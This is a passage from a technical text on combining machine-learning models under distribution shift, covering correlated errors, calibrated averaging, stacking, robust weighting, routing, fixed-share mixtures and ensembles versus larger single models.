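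Distribution shift can make voting lower accuracy instead of raising it. If a shift cuts each model's accuracy to 45% and the errors are still independent, a majority vote of three models is right 42.5% of the time. With 101 models, it is right about 16% of the time. *Hidden Clones* (2026) traces this reasoning to Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that adding independent voters improves a majority decision if each voter is right more often than wrong.

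Real models' errors are rarely independent. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) works out a simple case, in which m models give equally noisy scores and the noise of any two has correlation η. Together they are worth

m / (1 + η(m − 1))

independent models. If η is 0.5, three models are worth 1.5 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.98. The limit is 1/η, or 2 here, however many models someone adds.

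### How often models make the same mistakes

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, studied 82 image classifiers, pairing a standard convolutional network, ResNet-50, with others of similar accuracy. They measured how much each pair's errors differed by counting the photographs that exactly one of the two classified correctly. The count was lowest when the networks differed only in their random initial weights. It rose when they differed in training settings, then in architecture, then in training objective, and it was highest when they were trained on different datasets.

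The least similar pair combined best. The ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.5% and ALIGN, which had learned from captioned images, had 75.5%, but together they reached 83.4%. CLIP, which had also learned from captions, was better on human-made objects, while the ResNet-50 was better on nature. Each tended to be more confident on the pictures that only it got right, so averaging usually gave the right answer on them. Even combining a classifier that had 82.9% accuracy with models that all scored below 78% gave 86.7%.

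Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. With a second set of 349 models and harder questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed, which suggests that voting helps less as models improve.

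*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model, with 84.3% of questions right compared with 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong usually agreed on the same wrong option.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if errors are independent, the best set of k models to combine is the k most accurate. If errors are correlated, a less accurate but more varied set can do better. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to find varied models without labelled questions. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's answers compressed together, after adjusting for the answers' length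 and mix of characters. Pairs whose answers compressed poorly together shared fewer mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks.

Tieman and Markou then chose sets of five models by this measure. Under majority vote, these sets gave 11.4 wrong and 72.4 right answers per 100 questions, while random sets of equally capable models gave 12.7 wrong and 71.6 right. The researchers say the gain is small partly because the 38 models are similar to each other.

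### Fixed ways of combining models

Plain averaging works best when the models are about equally accurate and equally well calibrated. It often helps under mild distribution shifts. *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) cites a comparison in which random forests lost less accuracy than single learners on many small artificial datasets.

One overconfident model can spoil an average. Suppose one model gives "tumour" 99% but is right in only 70% of such cases, while a second gives "healthy" 80% for the same patient and is right in 80% of such cases. The plain average gives "tumour" 59.5%. Calibration, which adjusts a model's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out data, cuts the first model's 99% to 70%. The average then gives "tumour" 45%, so the combined prediction changes to "healthy".

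In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) used this method to combine a standard model with a robust one. The standard model used any feature that predicted the label in training. The robust model came from a training method that discourages reliance on features that may mislead after a shift. They calibrated both on familiar data only. The last column of the table covers shifts in which a feature that went with one label in training goes with the opposite label afterwards. The figures in that column are for the group of examples on which each model did worst.

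| Model | Familiar data | 11 natural shifts | 3 shifts that reverse a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% | 61% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% | 83% |
| Calibrated average | 90.3% | 74.5% | about 75% |

The calibrated average beat both models on familiar data and under the natural shifts. It also beat pairs of standard models and pairs of robust models, so the benefit came from combining different biases. When a feature reversed, however, the robust model alone did better than the average.

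If new blocks arrive unpainted, the colour model gives each bin 50%, so the average picks the same bin as the shape model. If the supplier swaps the two colours, the colour model is as confident as before but usually wrong, and it can make the average wrong too. Averaging therefore relies on models becoming less confident when their features stop working.

Stacking learns how to combine the models, usually by choosing the weights that give the lowest error on held-out data. It assumes that new data will resemble the held-out data, so, like cross-validation, it is weaker after a shift. Kumar and colleagues found that stacking did about as well as calibrated averaging on familiar data, but its accuracy averaged 72.1% across the 14 shifts, compared with 74.7% for calibrated averaging. The standard model does better on familiar data, so weights tuned on that data give it too much influence after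 a shift.

Weights can also take possible shifts into account. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, first set a target loss τ for familiar data. They then chose the weights with the smallest κ for which

loss ≤ τ + κ × (size of the shift)

for every possible change in how common each label is. They call κ the fragility of the combination. They tested the method on eight language models, using film reviews with five grades and questions of six types. For the most severe shift, the test set contained only the class that the models found hardest.

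| Way of combining | Film reviews | Question types |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 25.3% | 60.8% |
| Equal weights | 25.1% | 61.7% |
| Weights tuned for average loss | 28.3% | 67.1% |
| Weights tuned for the worst case | 32.5% | 69.9% |
| Weights tuned for low fragility | 36.3% | 72.0% |

The gains over a single model were smaller. Averaged over all levels of shift, the low-fragility combination beat the best single model by 0.4 points on film reviews and 2.8 on question types. It was also ahead by 0.6 points on later news headlines and 0.5 on online comments. Weights tuned for average loss did no better than the best single model on question types, headlines or comments. Choosing τ still involves a trade-off. On film reviews, raising τ improved accuracy after a severe shift but lowered it without a shift.

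Another method averages the networks' weights, producing one network that takes no more computation to run than a single member. The networks must have the same architecture and usually must have started from the same pretrained weights, because otherwise their units may not correspond. For example, a network with two ReLU units can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Swapping the units gives another network that computes x, but its input weights are −1 and 1 instead of 1 and −1, and so are its output weights. Averaging the two networks makes every weight zero, so the result outputs 0 for every input. Kumar and colleagues add that finding the best mix of two sets of weights may require data from after the shift.

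### Routing each input to one model

Averaging uses every model on every input, whereas routing picks one model per input. In the pedestrian-detection example, Model A was wrong on 2% of day images and 20% of night images, and Model B was wrong on 6% of both. If customers use the system equally often by day and by night, sending day images to A and night images to B gives an error rate of 4%.

This assumes that the router can identify the kind of input. If it mistakes day for night, or night for day, in a fraction r of cases, regardless of how hard the image is, the error is (4 + 9r)%. Routing beats Model B as long as r is below 2/9, or about 22%. A new kind of input, such as fog, may suit neither model, and the router has no basis for choosing between them.

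*MLLM-Routed Heterogeneous Ensembles for Robust Cross-Dataset Image Classification* (2026) routes images among classifiers with different strengths. DINOv3 was the most accurate on facial expressions and CLIP models on satellite images. When the data come from such different sources, choosing a model for each input has an advantage over using one model for all inputs.

The advantage is less obvious within a single dataset. *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?* (2026) compared a fixed combination of models with one that changes across regions of the input space, for predicting quantities when the data distribution shifts. A direct test predicted the gain from the changing combination better than the size of the shift or the disagreement among the models did. The test chooses the best model for each region on some labelled examples and measures the gain on others. Across 12 datasets, the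 measured gain had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the actual gain. Using separate examples was important because a model can look best in a region by luck.

### Following a best model that changes

If correct answers arrive soon after the predictions, the weights can keep changing while the models are in use. The mixture of forecasters described earlier does this, and its total log loss stays within a few bits of its best member's. But that guarantee only compares the mixture with a single member used for the whole sequence. Suppose forecaster A gives 90% to the actual event on each of the first 100 days and 50% on each of the next 100, while forecaster B does the reverse. After day 100, the odds in favour of A are 1.8¹⁰⁰ to 1, and they take another 100 days to become even. Over the 200 days, the mixture has a total log loss of 115 bits, the same as A and B. Using A for the first 100 days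 and B for the rest would give a loss of only 30 bits.

A variant called fixed share handles such changes better. After each update, it takes a small share α of every member's weight and divides the total equally among all m members, so no member's weight can fall close to zero. With α = 1%, B overtakes A seven days after the change instead of 100.

The bound follows from the earlier one, because fixed share is equivalent to a mixture over schedules that say which member to follow each day. A schedule with k switches over T days has a weight of at least

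(1/m) · (α/m)^k · (1 − α)^(T−1−k).

By the same argument as before, the extra loss compared with that schedule is at most

log₂ m + k · log₂(m/α) + (T − 1 − k) · log₂(1/(1 − α)).

For the two forecasters, with one switch in 200 days and α = 1%, this comes to 11.5 bits. Fixed share therefore loses at most 42 bits in total, compared with 115 for the ordinary mixture. But its guarantee is slightly weaker when the best member never changes, with an extra loss of up to 3.9 bits instead of 1.

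The choice of α is itself a bias, because it is a guess about how often the best model changes. Each switch adds about 7.6 bits to the bound here, so the guarantee is of little use if the best model changes every few days. The method also needs at least one model that does well after the shift, and it offers no protection until the first labels from after the shift arrive.

### Several models or one larger one

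Running k models takes about k times as much computation as running one, so a fair test compares an ensemble with a single larger model that uses the same total computation. Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024) proved in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* that the single model has lower error in one simple setting, regression on randomly chosen features with a well-tuned ridge penalty. In this setting, splitting a fixed total number of features among more models raises the error. Despite the paper's title, this result is separate from Wolpert's theorem. The ensemble members differ only in their random features, and averaging them removes some of the randomness but none of the error they all share. We can therefore conclude little from this result about combining models with different biases.

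Experiments have given conflicting results. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found that one larger network could match the accuracy and robustness of an ensemble, and that an ensemble's accuracy on shifted data depended mainly on its accuracy on familiar data. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes experiments in which ensembles of small networks clearly beat one larger network on shifted data, although their accuracy on familiar data was similar.

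A test with image encoders suggests that the benefit of adding a second model depends on how good the first one is. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) added the image encoder DINOv3 to two versions of PE-Core, an encoder trained on captioned images. The addition helped the smaller version on all four shifted test sets and hurt the larger version on all four, lowering its average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.8%. The smaller version and DINOv3 together averaged 71.9%, at about half the speed of one small encoder. The larger version alone was far more accurate than this pair, though it took more computation to run.

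For language models, the choice between training one large model and combining several depends on whether data or computation is scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited training data to 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) but put no limit on computation. Their fitted curve for a single model levels off at a loss of 3.43, however large the model. An ensemble of 300-million-parameter models levels off at 3.34, or 3.27 with settings tuned for ensembles, and three such models already had a loss below 3.43. The best ensemble members were trained for longer and with less regularisation than the best single model. In the theoretical model of *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), widening one network was also better at low budgets, and training several was better at high ones.

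Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared ensembles with single language models that had the same total number of parameters or the same training compute. Most of the ensembles still had a higher loss, but the gap generally shrank as the models grew. This is because, in their fitted curves, a tenfold increase in the Pythia models' parameters reduces the part of the loss that a better model could remove by about 36%, but reduces the spread between two copies by only about 27%. Averaging therefore removes a growing share of that part of the loss. On specialised data such as music, chess games and mathematical proofs, where the members disagreed more, some ensembles already beat the larger single model. The prediction that ensembles will win more generally at large scale relies on extending these curves beyond the sizes tested.

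Building an ensemble with less compute gives up much of the benefit. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that two models that share the first half of their training lose about 63% of the spread that fully separate training would give. Training only small add-on weights after the split reduces the spread further. In pairs that split about 60% of the way through training, it was two to four times smaller than when all the weights were trained after the split.

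Distillation also reduces the computation needed to run an ensemble, by training one network to imitate the combined predictions. Kim, Kotha and colleagues distilled eight models into one with 300 million parameters, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model of that size. They measured this on text from the same source as the training data, so the result does not show how much of the improvement the single network would keep after a distribution shift.
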